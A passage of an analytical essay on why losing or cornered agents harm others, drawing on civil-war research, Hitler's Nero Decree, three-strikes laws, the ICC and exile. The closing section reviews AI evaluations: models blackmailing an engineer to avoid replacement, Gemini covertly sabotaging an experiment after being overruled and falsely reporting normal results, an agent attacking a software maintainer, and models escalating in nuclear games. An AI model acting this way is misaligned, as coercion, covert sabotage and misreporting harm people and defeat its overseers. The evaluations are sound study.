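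In *Rebel Tactics*, a model by the political scientist Bueno de Mesquita, a government's successful campaigns against rebels may lead to more irregular violence, which includes terrorism and guerrilla attacks. The campaigns show that the rebels are weak, so fewer people are willing to join. For example, suppose conventional war gains the rebels 3 per fighter, minus a fixed loss of 100, and irregular attacks gain them 1 per fighter. With 60 fighters, conventional war is worth 80 and irregular attacks 60. With 40 fighters, the figures are 20 and 40, so the smaller group turns to irregular attacks.

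Irregular tactics are common even without a recent defeat. Bueno de Mesquita cites a finding that rebels relied on them in about two-thirds of civil wars since the Second World War. Irregular tactics also include ambushes of soldiers, so irregular violence can increase without more civilians dying.

The same model explains why rebels keep fighting when it seems to do them no good. Suppose another month of attacks brings the group a net loss of 1, but also a 10 per cent chance of a change in fortune worth 20. The expected value of continuing is 0.1 × 20 − 1 = 1, so the group continues. The chance of such a reversal matters most in unpredictable wars. A group that looks doomed may be fighting because it still sees a chance, which makes it a poor example of an agent that expects to lose.

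In the model, fighting also makes further fighting more likely by ruining peaceful ways to earn a living. A farmer whose market has closed gives up less by joining the rebels than one who can still sell his crops. War can therefore create people with little to lose, though what they do then depends on what they want.

### When outsiders change the balance

The most direct evidence comes from civil wars in which a foreign army intervenes and makes one side relatively weaker. Wood, Kathman and Gent examined such cases in *Armed intervention and civilian victimization in intrastate conflicts* (2012), using data on armed interventions and civilian casualties from 1989 to 2005. The results supported their predictions that the side receiving help would become less violent towards civilians and the side facing the new opponent would become more violent.

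*Do Military Interventions Reduce Killings of Civilians in Civil Wars?* (The Monkey Cage, 2013) quotes two reasons why a weakened side becomes more violent toward civilians. A declining side needs more resources just when it is becoming less able to collect them. It is also losing the control and policing that kept people from defecting, so it turns to more violent methods. Both reasons concern staying in the war, so they can apply even to a side that still has hope and does not enjoy hurting anyone.

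The study has an advantage over comparisons of weak and strong groups. It found that the two sides' killing of civilians changed in opposite directions around the time that foreign armies arrived, whereas both sides should have killed more if the wars had simply become bloodier.

Foreign governments don't intervene at random, however. They may support rebels because the government the rebels are fighting is becoming more brutal and the rebels seem more decent. Suppose a government kills 300 civilians in one month and would kill 1,000 in the next, but a foreign army intervenes for the rebels and the government kills 700 instead. Killings rose by 400 after the intervention, even though it saved 300 lives. Statistical adjustments can reduce this bias if researchers can measure what prompted the intervention, but a government's secret plans are hard to measure.

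Slate's *Military Interventions Increase Civilian Deaths* (2013) simplified the result when it reported that helping rebels leads to more civilian deaths by making government forces more desperate. The total also depends on how much less violent the rebels become. If the government kills 200 more people but the rebels kill 500 fewer, total deaths fall by 300.

Other researchers doubt that the balance of power is enough to explain violence against civilians. *Money, Power, and Respect*, a doctoral dissertation at Tufts University, describes the existing explanations of how intervention affects civilians as competing and proposes a theory that goes beyond structural ones. In *Military Capacity and State-perpetrated Killings during Internal Conflicts*, Chae accepts that a weak army may kill more civilians, because its commanders lose control of their soldiers, who grow desperate and can't single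 out the people they are looking for. But if killing civilians serves the government's aims, a stronger army is better able to do it.

For the three-step game, Chae's argument implies that as a side weakens, it may have more reason to do harm but less ability to do it. An agent that wanted to cause as much harm as possible and foresaw its decline would do best to start while it was still strong, before the usual signs of desperation appeared. Researchers who looked only at the last months of a war would miss harm done earlier.

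Theories of why wars start have developed largely apart from this research. Fearon's account of power shifts explains why a declining side might attack, but not how it will then treat civilians. Kikuta, Inata and Maekawa try to connect the two questions in *Fearon–Kalyvas Model* (2025), a preliminary paper that combines Fearon's theory with the political scientist Stathis Kalyvas's work on violence and the control of territory. Their model of civil war includes both battles and violence against civilians.

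### Motives behind the violence

The same massacre can serve several purposes. *Violence Against Civilians in Civil Wars* (Azam and Hoeffler, 2002) compares two of them. Soldiers may divide their time between fighting and terrorising civilians for loot, which adds to their resources. Or they may terrorise civilians to drive them from their homes, which leaves the enemy with fewer places to hide and less support.

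The table compares the main motives with the three reasons for harm introduced at the start: wanting the harm itself, fighting to win, and extortion. The last column shows what each motive would imply if a side became certain it would lose.

| Motive | Closest reason for harm | Expected change once defeat is certain |
|---|---|---|
| Coercing the enemy | Extortion, or fighting to win | Stops, unless the enemy might still offer better terms |
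| Controlling the population | Fighting to win | Stops, because obedience is no longer useful |
| Looting | Fighting to win, if the loot supplies the war | May increase as soldiers take what they can |
| Revenge | Wanting the harm | Continues or increases |
| Ideology | Depends on the ideology | Continues if the victims' deaths are a goal in themselves |

Looting differs from the other cases because the soldier wants property and the victims' suffering is a by-product, so he might be just as willing to rob an empty house. It is still front-loading in the sense of using a power before it disappears, because a soldier who will lose his weapon next week has a strong reason to steal this week, whether or not the theft helps his side.

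Most of the studies explain violence by coercion, control or looting. They therefore support the idea that sides under pressure harm civilians as a means to something else much more than the idea that a losing side decides to cause suffering because it has run out of time. Revenge may still be common, since a commander can give a military reason for an order that his soldiers carry out with hatred, and casualty figures can't be used to separate the two motives.

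Leaders whose ideology makes killing civilians one of their main goals may start long before defeat is in sight. Nazi Germany began the systematic murder of Jews in the Soviet Union in the summer of 1941, while its armies were advancing.

### Hitler's demolition order of March 1945

By the spring of 1945, Adolf Hitler faced almost certain defeat. American troops captured a bridge over the Rhine on 7 March, and Germany's last offensive, in Hungary, collapsed on 16 March. Two days later Albert Speer, the armaments minister, sent Hitler a memorandum. According to The National WWII Museum's *Sealing the Third Reich's Downfall*, Speer reported that the economy could last another four to eight weeks at most and urged Hitler to do everything possible to help the population survive.

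On 19 March 1945, in an order now often called the Nero Decree, Hitler told German forces and officials to destroy transport, communications, industry and supplies inside Germany if the enemy might use them "either now or later". The army was to destroy military targets. The Nazi Party's regional leaders (Gauleiters) and the commissioners for defence were to destroy factories and other valuable property. The decree voided any order to the contrary.

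The order's stated military reason was that installations left intact or only temporarily disabled would be of no use to Germany after it recaptured the territory, because the retreating enemy would destroy everything anyway.

This reason depends on Germany recapturing the territory. If the war would be over in eight weeks, as Speer had estimated, a power station that took six months to repair would be as useless to the Allied armies as one in ruins. Destroying it would make little difference to the fighting but would leave Germans without electricity long after the war.

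Speer gave another explanation in a letter to Hitler on 29 March. He recalled Hitler telling him on the evening of 18 March that if the war was lost, the nation would be lost too, and that there was no need to consider what people would need for even a primitive existence. Hitler had said that the nation had proved the weaker one and the future belonged to the "stronger eastern nation". He had added that those who survived would be the less valuable, because the good had been killed.

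If Speer's account is accurate, Hitler meant to harm his own people, who had disappointed him, more than the enemy. That doesn't fit the spite of an agent that wants its opponent to lose, since he reportedly thought the future would belong to the Soviet Union and that it deserved this. Some of his remarks express indifference to whether Germans lived or died, but his statement that it was "better to destroy even these things" goes beyond indifference.

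The timing fits the argument that an agent with nothing to lose no longer has its usual reasons for restraint. While Hitler still hoped to win, Germany's factories and railways were valuable to him. Once he believed the war was lost and the nation had no future, by his own standards he would lose almost nothing by destroying them. He already had contempt for the weak, and the prospect of defeat removed a strong reason not to act on it.

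In CASSIS's *Prof. Dr. Ulrich Schlie on Hitler's "Nero Order" of 19 March 1945* (2025), the historian Ulrich Schlie attributes the order to fanaticism, a loss of contact with reality and Hitler's belief that his own fate and the German people's were the same. Speer said much the same about the two fates when he testified at Nuremberg, in a transcript that Harvard Law School has published. The behavior of a leader who has lost touch with reality is weak evidence about what a rational agent would do, though Hitler's reported reasoning is internally consistent.

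Most of the evidence for Hitler's private reasons comes from Speer, who later had good reason to present himself as an opponent of the destruction. His letter is better evidence than his testimony because he wrote it before the defeat and addressed it to Hitler, the one man who could contradict it, though he added that he might have misunderstood.

By the end of March, Speer had persuaded Hitler to give him sole authority over how to carry out the order. According to the National WWII Museum, Hitler realised Speer would almost certainly obstruct the order. German archives hold amendments to it dated 30 March and 7 April, with corrections in both men's handwriting. Germany never fully carried out the order. The historian Ian Kershaw, quoted by the museum, calls this the first obvious sign that Hitler's authority was weakening.

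Unlike Hitler, Speer could expect to outlive the regime. He was 40 and would have to live in whatever remained of Germany. In his letter to Hitler, he gave patriotic reasons for sparing the country. He may also have hoped that the Allies would treat him better if he prevented the destruction, but he would hardly have told Hitler so. The Nuremberg judges did count his opposition to the order in his favour, according to the judgment reproduced by PHDN, though he couldn't have known in March 1945 that they would. They still sentenced him to twenty years in prison.

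None of this makes Speer a humanitarian, since he had helped to run a vast system of slave labour. On the same day as his plea for the population, he wrote another memorandum calling for drastic measures to defend Germany at the Oder and the Rhine. Schwendemann's *Drastic Measures to Defend the Reich at the Oder and the Rhine* (2003) examines that memorandum. Speer was therefore willing to prolong a war that was killing people every day while he tried to save the bridges and factories that survivors would need.

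### Limits of the comparison

Hitler's certainty of defeat in March 1945 was unusual. Most armed groups don't know that they will lose, and those that do often surrender, negotiate or flee. A study of groups that are still fighting would leave these out and so make expected defeat look more dangerous than it is. For example, if ten groups realise that they are beaten, and eight give up quietly while two fight on and commit massacres, the study would include only the two.

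An army or a rebel group also consists of many people, who don't all want the same thing. Suppose blowing up a bridge requires five people in turn to pass on or carry out an order, and each has an 80 per cent chance of obeying. The bridge is then destroyed only about 33 per cent of the time. If the leader can replace anyone who refuses with a fanatic, refusals no longer protect the bridge. A single agent that carries out its own decisions has no subordinates who could refuse.

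Having many members can also make a group more violent. *Rebel Organisation and One-Sided Violence* (Ottmann, 2012), a study of sub-Saharan Africa from 1989 to 2007, found that divisions among a rebel group's leaders made the group more likely to begin attacking civilians. A group may therefore commit atrocities that its leaders didn't decide on together, and its violence may be better evidence of its internal quarrels than of its chance of winning.

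Many governments and rebel groups largely avoid attacking civilians, partly because they want support at home and abroad. They expect that they, or at least their supporters, will need that support after the war. An agent that expected to lose everything and cared about nobody who would survive it would lack this reason for restraint. Whether ordinary armies spare civilians or brutalize them is therefore only weak evidence of what such an agent would do.

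Very few people who fight wars value suffering for its own sake, and the records aren't designed to identify those who do. Researchers count deaths, or note whether a government used methods such as bombing and starvation. An agent that wanted suffering might prefer to keep its victims alive, so it could do great harm while adding little to the death count.

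## Evidence on whether punishment deters those already guilty

Criminal law allows a more direct test of deterrence than war does, because it sets the penalty for each act in advance. But it is hard to find people in the position of the weaker agent on day 60, which has already done harm and still faces punishment. A burglar who has served his sentence has also done harm, but he can stay free by committing no more crimes. The agent may gain nothing by stopping if it already expects the heaviest punishment the winner can inflict.

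### California's three-strikes law

In 1994 California passed a law under which people with two convictions for serious or violent felonies faced 25 years to life in prison for any further felony. For them, a theft could then bring the same sentence as a robbery. Under the theory of marginal deterrence, such a law should lead some people to give up crime and others to commit worse crimes.

Iyengar (2008), in *I'd Rather Be Hanged for a Sheep than a Lamb*, looked for both effects in the records of people arrested in Los Angeles, San Francisco and San Diego between 1990 and 1999. The study compares people who had committed the same crimes in a different order. On Iyengar's reading of the law, every felony after the first serious one also counted as a strike. Burglary was on the list of serious crimes and theft was not, so a man who committed a theft and then a burglary had one strike, while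 a man who committed the burglary first had two. Iyengar measured how such people differed before 1994 and attributed any change in the difference to the law.

People with one strike became 9 percentage points less likely to commit another crime within two years of release, a fall of 18 per cent. For people with two strikes, the fall was 14 points, or 28 per cent. But those with two strikes who did reoffend were more likely to choose a violent crime, an increase the paper variously puts at 8, 9 and about 10 points. They committed more robberies and fewer burglaries. Murder didn't increase, which Iyengar attributes to the death penalty, because premeditated murder could still bring a harsher punishment.

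Iyengar estimates that the law still reduced violent crime overall, stopping 74,000 violent crimes a year by leading people to give up crime and adding 21,000 by making the remaining crimes worse. That is a net fall of 53,000, although offenders also moved about 50,000 crimes of all kinds to other states.

The shift towards violence could have happened without anyone switching to a worse crime. Suppose 100 people would have reoffended, 30 of them violently, and the law deters 20 of the non-violent ones. The violent share then rises from 30 per cent to 37.5 per cent (30 out of 80), although nobody has become more violent. Iyengar accepts that this could explain much of the result, but points out that rapes accompanied by burglary or theft charges became more common, which suggests that some burglars committed worse crimes than they would have before.

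A more serious problem is that the study is wrong about the law. In California only serious or violent felonies counted as strikes, so the later theft didn't add one, and both men in the example had one strike. Where the study compared pairs like these, both men faced the same penalty, so the law can't explain a difference between them.

Helland and Tabarrok (2007) compared people with two strikes to people who had been tried twice for strike offences but convicted of a lesser crime at one of the trials. Those with two strikes had about 15 per cent fewer arrests, but nearly all the difference was in arrests for drug crimes. Iyengar objects that the law also changed how many defendants went to trial, so the two groups may not have been alike.

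A robber with two strikes facing a witness is much closer to the agent on day 60. He has already committed the crime that could put him in prison for life. Killing the witness might keep him out of prison, and if it didn't, it would add little to his sentence.

Marvell and Moody (2001), in *The Lethal Effects of Three-Strikes Laws*, tested whether this happens. They compared homicides in all 50 American states from 1970 to 1998, when 24 states adopted such laws. Homicides were 10 to 12 per cent higher than expected soon after a state passed its law, and 23 to 29 per cent higher in the long run. Such an increase doesn't require many robbers to reason this way. There were about 6 homicides for every 1,000 other violent crimes, so if one violent crime in 1,000 turned into a killing because of the law, homicides would rise by about 17 per cent.

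However, most of these states hardly used their laws. By 2000 California had sentenced more than 40,000 people under its law, while no other state had reached 1,000, according to figures Iyengar cites. Yet Marvell and Moody found an increase in almost all 24 states. They suggest criminals may have wrongly believed the law applied to them, which is possible but hard to check. Homicides were falling across the country at the time but fell less in the states with these laws, so anything else that slowed the fall there could have produced the same result.

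Killing a witness also attracts more police attention. In 1997 police solved about 66 per cent of murders and 26 per cent of robberies, so a robber who kills may be more likely to go to prison, even if the sentence is the same. The theory is sound for a robber who is sure the witness would identify him, but there is only weak evidence that many robbers have acted on it.

### Leaders who fight on to avoid punishment

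A national leader who is losing a war resembles the agent on day 60 more closely than most criminals do, because the punishment for losing may come whatever the leader does next. In *Fighting for Survival*, Goemans (2000) distinguishes three outcomes for defeated leaders, who may stay in power, lose power, or lose power and also suffer exile, prison or death. Only leaders of mixed regimes, which are neither full democracies nor full dictatorships, are likely to suffer the third outcome even after a moderate defeat.

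The usual explanation is that a democratic leader can lose office peacefully, and a dictator can often suppress the opposition and survive. The ruler of a mixed regime has used enough repression to make enemies but not enough to stop them.

Suppose victory is worth 100 to any leader and a disastrous defeat is worth −50. A democratic leader who accepts a moderate defeat loses office, which is worth −10. With a 10 per cent chance of victory, fighting on is worth 0.1 × 100 − 0.9 × 50 = −35, so the leader settles. The ruler of a mixed regime who accepts the same terms goes to prison, which is worth −50, so this ruler fights on. The democratic leader would prefer fighting only if the chance of victory were above about 27 per cent, while the ruler of the mixed regime would fight on with any chance at all, which political scientists call *gambling for resurrection*.

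The second leader isn't braver or crueller than the first, but has no further penalty to fear from a disastrous defeat.

Goemans (2000), in *War and Punishment*, argues that Germany's rulers in the First World War feared what would happen to them at home if they made peace without gains to show for the suffering, so they had reason to keep demanding more even as their prospects worsened. *Regime Type, the Fate of Leaders, and War* uses a related model to conclude that leaders concede more readily when losing office is less dangerous. Prorok (2013) extends the argument to civil wars, where leaders held responsible for the war have more to fear from losing it and therefore more reason to prolong it.

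As with the studies of violence against civilians, the main weakness is that researchers rarely know what leaders expected. They can see what happened to leaders afterwards, but a leader who fought on for two hopeless years may have been imprisoned for doing so. Mixed regimes may also have fought longer for other reasons, such as their governments being too divided to agree on terms. And the studies examine whether leaders go on fighting, not how they treat civilians.

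### International trials and the loss of exile

For much of the twentieth century, a leader facing defeat could escape punishment by moving abroad. A leader who stays in exchange for a promise of mercy has to trust the new rulers to keep it, and exile avoids much of this commitment problem. Idi Amin of Uganda, whose government had killed a great many people, fled in 1979 and lived out his life in Saudi Arabia.

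That changed in 1998. In July, governments agreed to create the International Criminal Court (ICC), which tries individuals for genocide, war crimes and crimes against humanity. In October, British police arrested Augusto Pinochet, the former ruler of Chile, for crimes committed under his rule. *Should I Stay or Should I Go?* (Krcmaric, 2018) compares leaders who had presided over mass atrocities ("culpable" leaders) with those who had not. Before 1998, the two groups went into exile at almost the same rate. Since then, culpable leaders have been about six times less likely than the others to go into exile.

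*Where Do Ousted Dictators Go?* (Escriba-Folch and Krcmaric, 2017) reports that innocent leaders still go into exile as often as before. The comparison with innocent leaders is the study's main strength, because a general loss of interest in exile, or a drop in the number of countries willing to take in any fallen ruler, should have affected guilty and innocent leaders alike.

In *The Justice Dilemma*, Krcmaric (2015) finds that civil wars since 1998 have lasted significantly longer when a culpable leader was in power, whereas a leader's guilt made no difference to their length before then. Krcmaric also finds that leaders have been about five times less likely to commit mass atrocities since 1998, and explains this by their wish to keep exile available. In *Leaders, Exile, and the Dilemmas of International Justice*, Krcmaric (2018) therefore argues that the threat of punishment may both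 deter innocent leaders from committing atrocities and prolong wars by giving guilty leaders a reason to stay in power.

The estimate for atrocities is less reliable than the one for exile. It compares leaders before and after 1998, and much else changed between those periods. For example, the end of the Cold War also ended the superpowers' habit of arming brutal allies. There are also few culpable leaders who face overthrow, so the results could change considerably if a handful of them had decided differently.

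Some guilty leaders have fought on, while others have gone into exile. The Foreign Service Journal (2021) notes that Krcmaric's later book examines Charles Taylor of Liberia and Muammar Gaddafi of Libya. Gaddafi fought until rebels killed him in October 2011, four months after the ICC issued a warrant for his arrest. Taylor accepted exile in Nigeria in 2003, although an international court had already charged him. Nigeria gave him up in 2006, and he is serving a 50-year sentence. Bashar al-Assad of Syria, whom Krcmaric named in 2018 as a leader clinging to power, fled to Russia in December 2024 when his army collapsed. Exile is still possible for a guilty leader who has a powerful protector, but he may not take it until he has no other option.

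A 2006 model by the political scientist Michael Gilligan suggests that a court needn't prolong wars. Some leaders would rather stand trial abroad than face their enemies at home. If other countries refuse asylum only to these leaders, they will surrender to the court, while leaders who would otherwise fight on can still go into exile. This works only if governments know which kind of leader they are dealing with and lose nothing by sheltering those who would otherwise fight on. In practice, a government that shelters a wanted leader may come under heavy pressure to hand him over.

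### Whether the International Criminal Court deters

*Can the International Criminal Court Deter Atrocity?* (Jo and Simmons 2017) is the fullest statistical test of the ICC. Jo and Simmons first published their results in 2016 and corrected an error in them a year later. They studied 101 countries that had had a civil war since 1945 and counted the civilians whom governments and rebel groups deliberately killed each year from 1989 to 2011.

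Governments that had joined the International Criminal Court killed an estimated 47% or so fewer civilians than governments outside it, with the other measured conditions the same. Killing also fell when the court opened more investigations and when countries wrote the crimes it prosecutes into their own law. Joining seemed to matter more in countries that received a lot of foreign aid or had a growing number of human rights groups. Jo and Simmons conclude that governments fear disgrace and the loss of support as well as prison.

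Rebels responded differently. The 2016 data had counted some groups twice. In the corrected data, rebel groups in member countries killed about 70 per cent more civilians than those elsewhere. Investigations were still associated with less killing by rebels, but Jo and Simmons describe this evidence as only marginally significant. One reason for the difference could be that a rebel leader who loses already expects his enemies to shoot him, so the threat of prison in The Hague would not increase the worst punishment he faces.

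A government that has decided to behave better may also be more willing to join a court that could try its officials. Jo and Simmons tried to allow for this by comparing similar countries and controlling for political reforms, but this may not remove the bias entirely. The data are also rough, since they come from media reports and cases without a reported figure are counted as zero.

The study is also limited as evidence about the weaker agent on day 60. The court can't try crimes committed before July 2002, so a government with a terrible past could join without its leaders facing trial there for those earlier crimes. The study therefore mostly tests a threat against people who could still avoid punishment altogether, and it measures killing by a whole government rather than the choices of a leader who already faced arrest.

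This helps to reconcile it with Krcmaric's work. They can both be right if the prospect of a trial prevents some first atrocities but also makes leaders who have already committed them harder to remove. In a review of the field, Dancy (2024) still finds scholars divided over whether international criminal law deters some atrocities, deters none, or may increase violence.

### Warnings to Hungary in 1944 and Iraq in 1991

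In two wars, the weaker side had already committed serious crimes when the stronger side warned it not to commit more. In each case, some of the harm the warning covered stopped or never happened, and some went ahead.

Germany occupied its ally Hungary in March 1944 but left the regent, Miklós Horthy, in office. Within days, President Roosevelt publicly warned that anyone who took part in deporting Jews to their deaths would be punished. Despite the warning, Hungarian police and German officials deported about 437,000 Jews between 15 May and 9 July, most of them to Auschwitz.

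In late June the United States sent Hungary a sharper warning, and the Pope and the King of Sweden appealed to Horthy directly. On 2 July American aircraft bombed Budapest heavily. Horthy ordered a halt to the deportations on about 7 July, when roughly 200,000 Jews remained in Budapest.

The American threat may well have influenced Horthy. Hungarian intelligence had intercepted telegrams from Allied diplomats in Switzerland that called for bombing government buildings and named officials to hold responsible. But he also had reason to fear a coup by the police units gathering in Budapest for the next deportations, and he brought loyal troops into the city to stop them. The Allies had landed in Normandy and the Soviet army was advancing, so defeat looked much closer in July than it had in March. Swiss newspapers had also published detailed accounts of Auschwitz, which made it hard to claim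 ignorance. With so many pressures in the same two weeks, nobody can isolate the effect of the American threat.

The same threat had little effect on others. Adolf Eichmann, the German officer in charge of the deportations, sent at least one more train despite the ban. In October the Germans removed Horthy and gave power to the Arrow Cross, a Hungarian fascist party, whose members murdered thousands of Jews in Budapest while Soviet troops surrounded the city. Horthy wanted to negotiate with the winners and could hope for decent treatment, but the Arrow Cross leaders had much less to hope for, and many wanted the killing for its own sake. After the war, Hungary executed the main officials behind the deportations. The Allies never tried Horthy, who died in Portugal in 1957.

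The warning to Iraq makes a cleaner comparison because a single letter covered several acts. On 9 January 1991, a week before the war to drive Iraq out of Kuwait, the American secretary of state, James Baker, brought Iraq's foreign minister a letter from President George H. W. Bush to Saddam Hussein. In it, Bush warned that Iraq would pay "a terrible price" if it used chemical or biological weapons or destroyed Kuwait's oil fields. Iraq had used chemical weapons against Iranian troops and Kurdish civilians in the 1980s. It didn't use them in this war, but its troops set fire to more than 600 oil wells.

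One explanation is that Saddam feared a nuclear attack. Baker wrote in his memoirs that he had deliberately given the Iraqis the impression that one was possible, although Bush had privately decided against nuclear retaliation. Some Iraqi officials later said the threat had worked, which would mean that a bluff prevented the harm.

The political scientist Scott Sagan is more cautious in *The Commitment Trap* (2000). Baker had also warned that if Iraq used chemical weapons, the United States would aim to remove its government as well as free Kuwait. That threat was easier to believe, and it put at risk what Saddam most wanted to keep. Sagan also warns that a leader whose nuclear threat fails may feel obliged to carry it out to protect his country's reputation, even if he never meant to.

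Iraq may also have had practical reasons for restraint. The coalition's troops had protective clothing, its aircraft had damaged Iraqi communications, and the ground war lasted only four days. Saddam may have been keeping the weapons in case the coalition attacked Baghdad. In a recording from January 1991, which American investigators described in 2004, he told his officials to have them ready for a case of great necessity. If so, the coalition's decision to stop short of Baghdad mattered as much as the warning, because Saddam still had a government to lose.

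The calculation was different for burning the oil wells. Iraq was about to lose Kuwait, so the wells would soon be worthless to it, much as German factories had become worthless to Hitler. The smoke could also hide Iraqi troops from aircraft. And Saddam could reasonably doubt that the coalition would march on Baghdad over burning oil. It did not, but a United Nations commission took part of Iraq's oil income until 2022 and paid out about $52 billion in compensation for the invasion, including damage to the oil fields.

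Saddam received the same words about both acts, but Iraq showed restraint in one case and caused destruction in the other, so the wording can't explain the difference. More likely explanations are how much Iraq would have gained from each act and what Saddam thought the coalition would actually do in response.

### Certain punishment or a pardon for stopping

The evidence gives a winner more reason to promise certain punishment before the harm begins than after it has begun. Governments that had joined the ICC killed fewer civilians, and leaders since 1998 seem to have been more careful to avoid mass atrocities. But once a leader is guilty, the certainty of punishment can remove the main reason to stop.

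Whether preventing atrocities outweighs prolonging wars depends on the size of each effect. Suppose that when safe exile is available to everyone, 5 leaders in 100 commit atrocities and each then fights for one more year before leaving. That makes 5 years of war under guilty leaders. If closing off exile reduces the number to 1 in 100, in line with Krcmaric's estimate, that leader would have to fight for 5 years to do as much damage. If it only halves the number, wars twice as long would cancel the benefit. Krcmaric's figures therefore support punishment as a general policy, provided that the fall in atrocities is real and the courts caused most of it.

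A winner facing one opponent who is already guilty has a different decision, because it can no longer prevent the first atrocity. *I’ll Be Back?* recounts that when the United States gave asylum to Ferdinand Marcos of the Philippines in 1986, the American congressman Stephen Solarz, a critic of Marcos's human rights record, called it "a price worth paying" to avoid massive bloodshed. But such a bargain may not end the harm. Justice in Conflict's *Before you go Supporting Exile for Gaddafi, Beware of What You Assume* (2011) pointed out that the rebels might commit their own atrocities after Gaddafi left.

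Statistics on amnesties are hard to interpret. Jo and Simmons found more killing by governments in countries that had accepted peacekeepers or granted amnesties. But countries mostly resort to these measures where the violence is already severe, so the finding may not mean that pardons encourage violence.

A pardon can also be conditional. In 2006 Italy released about 22,000 prisoners by suspending up to the last three years of their sentences. Anyone who committed another serious crime within five years had to serve the suspended part on top of the new sentence. *The Deterrent Effects of Prison* (Drago, Galbiati and Vertova, 2009) found that each extra month of suspended sentence made a former prisoner 0.16 percentage points less likely to reoffend. For an extra year, that comes to about 1.9 points, compared with an overall reoffending rate of about 11.5 per cent in the first seven months.

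People with a longer suspended sentence had also spent less time in prison for their original crime, which might itself have made them less likely to reoffend. Still, the result is encouraging for a winner that wants to pardon the first 60 days of harm without giving up its threat. The Italian prisoners had good reason to believe the state's offer, because the state had already freed them.

A leader at war who is promised safe exile usually has to give up power before learning whether the promise will be kept. Taylor's arrest gave his victims a trial they would not otherwise have had, but it also showed the next leader in his position that such a promise might not last.

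## Experiments with language models facing replacement, deadlines and threats

Researchers can put a language model through the same fictional crisis many times and change one detail, such as the threat it faces, which they can't do with a leader losing a real war. The experiments closest to the weaker agent's position are about blackmail, nuclear crises and bargaining, and each differs from it in important ways.

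### Blackmail by models facing replacement

In May 2025 Anthropic reported a test in which its model Claude Opus 4 acted as an assistant at a fictional company and could read emails. Some emails implied that another AI system would soon replace it, and others revealed that the engineer responsible for the replacement was having an affair. The model was instructed to consider the long-term consequences of its actions for its goals. According to PC Gamer, it blackmailed the engineer in 84 per cent of runs, and did so more often if the emails implied that its replacement had different values.

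A month later Anthropic published a study of 16 models from several companies. In the main scenario, an executive planned to wipe the model at 5 p.m., and the model had information about his affair. One blackmail message, quoted by VentureBeat, ended with "Cancel the 5pm wipe, and this information remains confidential."

| Model | Runs with blackmail |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 96% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96% |
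| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 95% |
| GPT-4.1 | 80% |
| Grok 3 Beta | 80% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79% |
| Llama 4 Maverick (adapted test) | 12% |
| o3 (adapted test) | 9% |
| o4-mini (adapted test) | 1% |

The last three figures, which appear in Particle.news' *Anthropic’s Study Finds Most Leading AI Models Will Resort to Blackmail*, come from altered versions of the scenario, so they aren't directly comparable with the others.

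Like the weaker agent, these models expected to lose and had only a few hours to act, but unlike an agent certain of defeat, they could still hope to prevent it. Their blackmail was extortion, because revealing the affair would gain them nothing once the wipe had happened. heise online's *Study* quotes GPT-4.5's reasoning that the threat of termination made it "imperative to act immediately", which is much like the reasoning of a declining state that attacks while it still can.

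The scenario gave the models two possible reasons to object. They faced replacement, and the company's new aims conflicted with the goal in their instructions. When the researchers removed both reasons, the models almost never blackmailed anyone, even though they still knew about the affair. Some models still took harmful actions when only one reason remained.

A model's stated wish to survive may not be what leads it to blackmail someone. *Thought Branches* (2025) tested this by changing sentences about self-preservation in models' reasoning and letting the models continue from there many times. The changes had little effect on how often the models resorted to blackmail.

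The main criticism is that the scenarios were contrived. They combined a secret, a deadline and a single person who could stop the wipe. The Decoder notes that the researchers had tailored the scenarios to Anthropic's models. In a more extreme version, described by Fortune (2025), a model could let an executive die by cancelling an emergency alert. Anthropic itself called that set-up "extremely contrived", according to Dataconomy.

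Models may also have treated the scenario as fiction. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the executive in about 55 per cent of runs when it said the situation was real, and in about 6.5 per cent when it said it was in a test. The headline rates are therefore a poor guide to how often a model would do this in real use. The behaviour still isn't harmless, since the model was more likely to do it when it thought a real person would suffer.

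### Newer models

Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* reports that no Claude model since Haiku 4.5, released in October 2025, has blackmailed anyone in this test. Anthropic thinks that the behaviour came mainly from the models' initial training on text, and that later training failed to discourage it.

When Anthropic trained a model on cases in which it had resisted similar temptations, its average rate of misconduct in three tests fell only from 22 to 15 per cent. When the examples also included reasoning about the model's values, the rate fell to 3 per cent. Training on advice to people facing ethical dilemmas worked equally well with far less data. In a separate experiment, training on documents about Claude's principles and stories about well-behaved AIs cut the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 per cent. None of this was deterrence, because the training changed what the models were inclined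 to do and left the penalty for blackmail inside the scenario the same.

A model may also score zero because it recognises the test. Willison quotes Anthropic's report on Haiku 4.5, in which Anthropic withheld the full results because the model often remarked that it was being evaluated. Anthropic also found that Claude Sonnet 4.5, after training on similar scenarios, had a blackmail rate near zero but misbehaved in unfamiliar situations much more often than later models.

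*Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) examined newer models from six companies for other kinds of misconduct. In one scenario, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro had objected to an experiment that it believed would remove a model's ability to withdraw consent. The project leader overruled it and scheduled the experiment for 10 p.m. The model reasoned that the team would restart the job if it cancelled it openly, so it secretly replaced a file to make the experiment have no effect, then reported that everything had gone normally.

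Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered in 19 of 20 runs and hid what it had done in 11 of them. Kimi K2.6 interfered secretly once in 20 runs. The other ten models never interfered secretly in 200 runs, although they sometimes blocked or altered the experiment and told the team. Gemini's secrecy fits the earlier point that open harm may hasten defeat. However, the researchers had searched for scenarios that would produce failures, and Gemini suggested in 12 of its 20 runs that it might be in a test.

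There has also been at least one real attempt at coercion. Lynch and colleagues describe an autonomous AI agent that offered a change to matplotlib, a widely used program for drawing graphs. When a volunteer maintainer rejected the change, the agent published a personal attack on him to make him reverse the decision. The agent carried out the harm instead of only threatening it, but it still stood to gain if he gave in.

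### Deadlines and threats in simulated nuclear crises

Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. Each turn, both sides announced what they intended to do and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The 30 options ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. The side that took the more severe action generally gained territory, and a lead of 5 points won the game outright. Twelve games had a deadline and nine were open-ended, with a limit of 40 turns.

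The deadline affected GPT-5.2 the most. It lost all four of its open-ended games against other models but won six of eight with a deadline. Payne's scale puts nuclear signalling, such as alerts and demonstrations, at 125, the use of tactical nuclear weapons at 450 and all-out nuclear war at 1,000. GPT-5.2's median peak level was 175 in games without a deadline and 900 in games with one.

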